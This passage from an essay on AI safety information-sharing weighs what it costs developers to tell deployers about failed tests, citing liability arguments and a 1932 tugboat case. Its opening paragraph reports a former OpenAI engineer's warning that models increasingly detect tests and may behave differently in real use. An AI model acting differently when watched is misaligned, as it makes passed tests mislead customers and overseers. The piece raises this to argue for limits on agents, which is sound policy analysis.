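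In The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports at OpenAI, warns that models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently in real use. Macondo had no equivalent problem, because cement behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. If a model behaves differently when tested, even a complete record of passed tests could mislead customers, and the deployer needs limits on what the agent can do as well as better test reports.

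### What sharing would cost

Sending an existing result takes very little work, but checking what it means can take much more, and deployers do much of that checking. If 5,000 deployers each spend two hours testing their products after a change notice, the total is 10,000 staff hours. The developer could reduce that total by running common tests once and publishing the results, though it could not test every deployer's combination of tools and instructions.

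Sharing information may also delay releases, cause false alarms and cost a supplier sales if its competitors stay silent. A written record of failures can become evidence in court, so some companies may prefer not to create one. Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation can reduce a responsible company's liability, and cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry. This is plausible for a company that acts on what it finds, but one that records a failed test and ignores it has probably made its legal position worse.

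Some of the money would buy only paperwork. *Safety culture for AI is important* warns that most safety measures turn into box-ticking if people do not care about safety. Companies could limit this waste by starting with information they already have that would change a specific decision, such as whether an agent needs approval to archive a file.

Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 court case that offers a way to weigh these costs. The court found that the owner of a tugboat without a working radio receiver had breached its duty of care, even though many tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. The same reasoning strongly supports telling customers about a failed test or a dangerous change. It supports expensive new tests less clearly, because their value depends on how much harm they could prevent.
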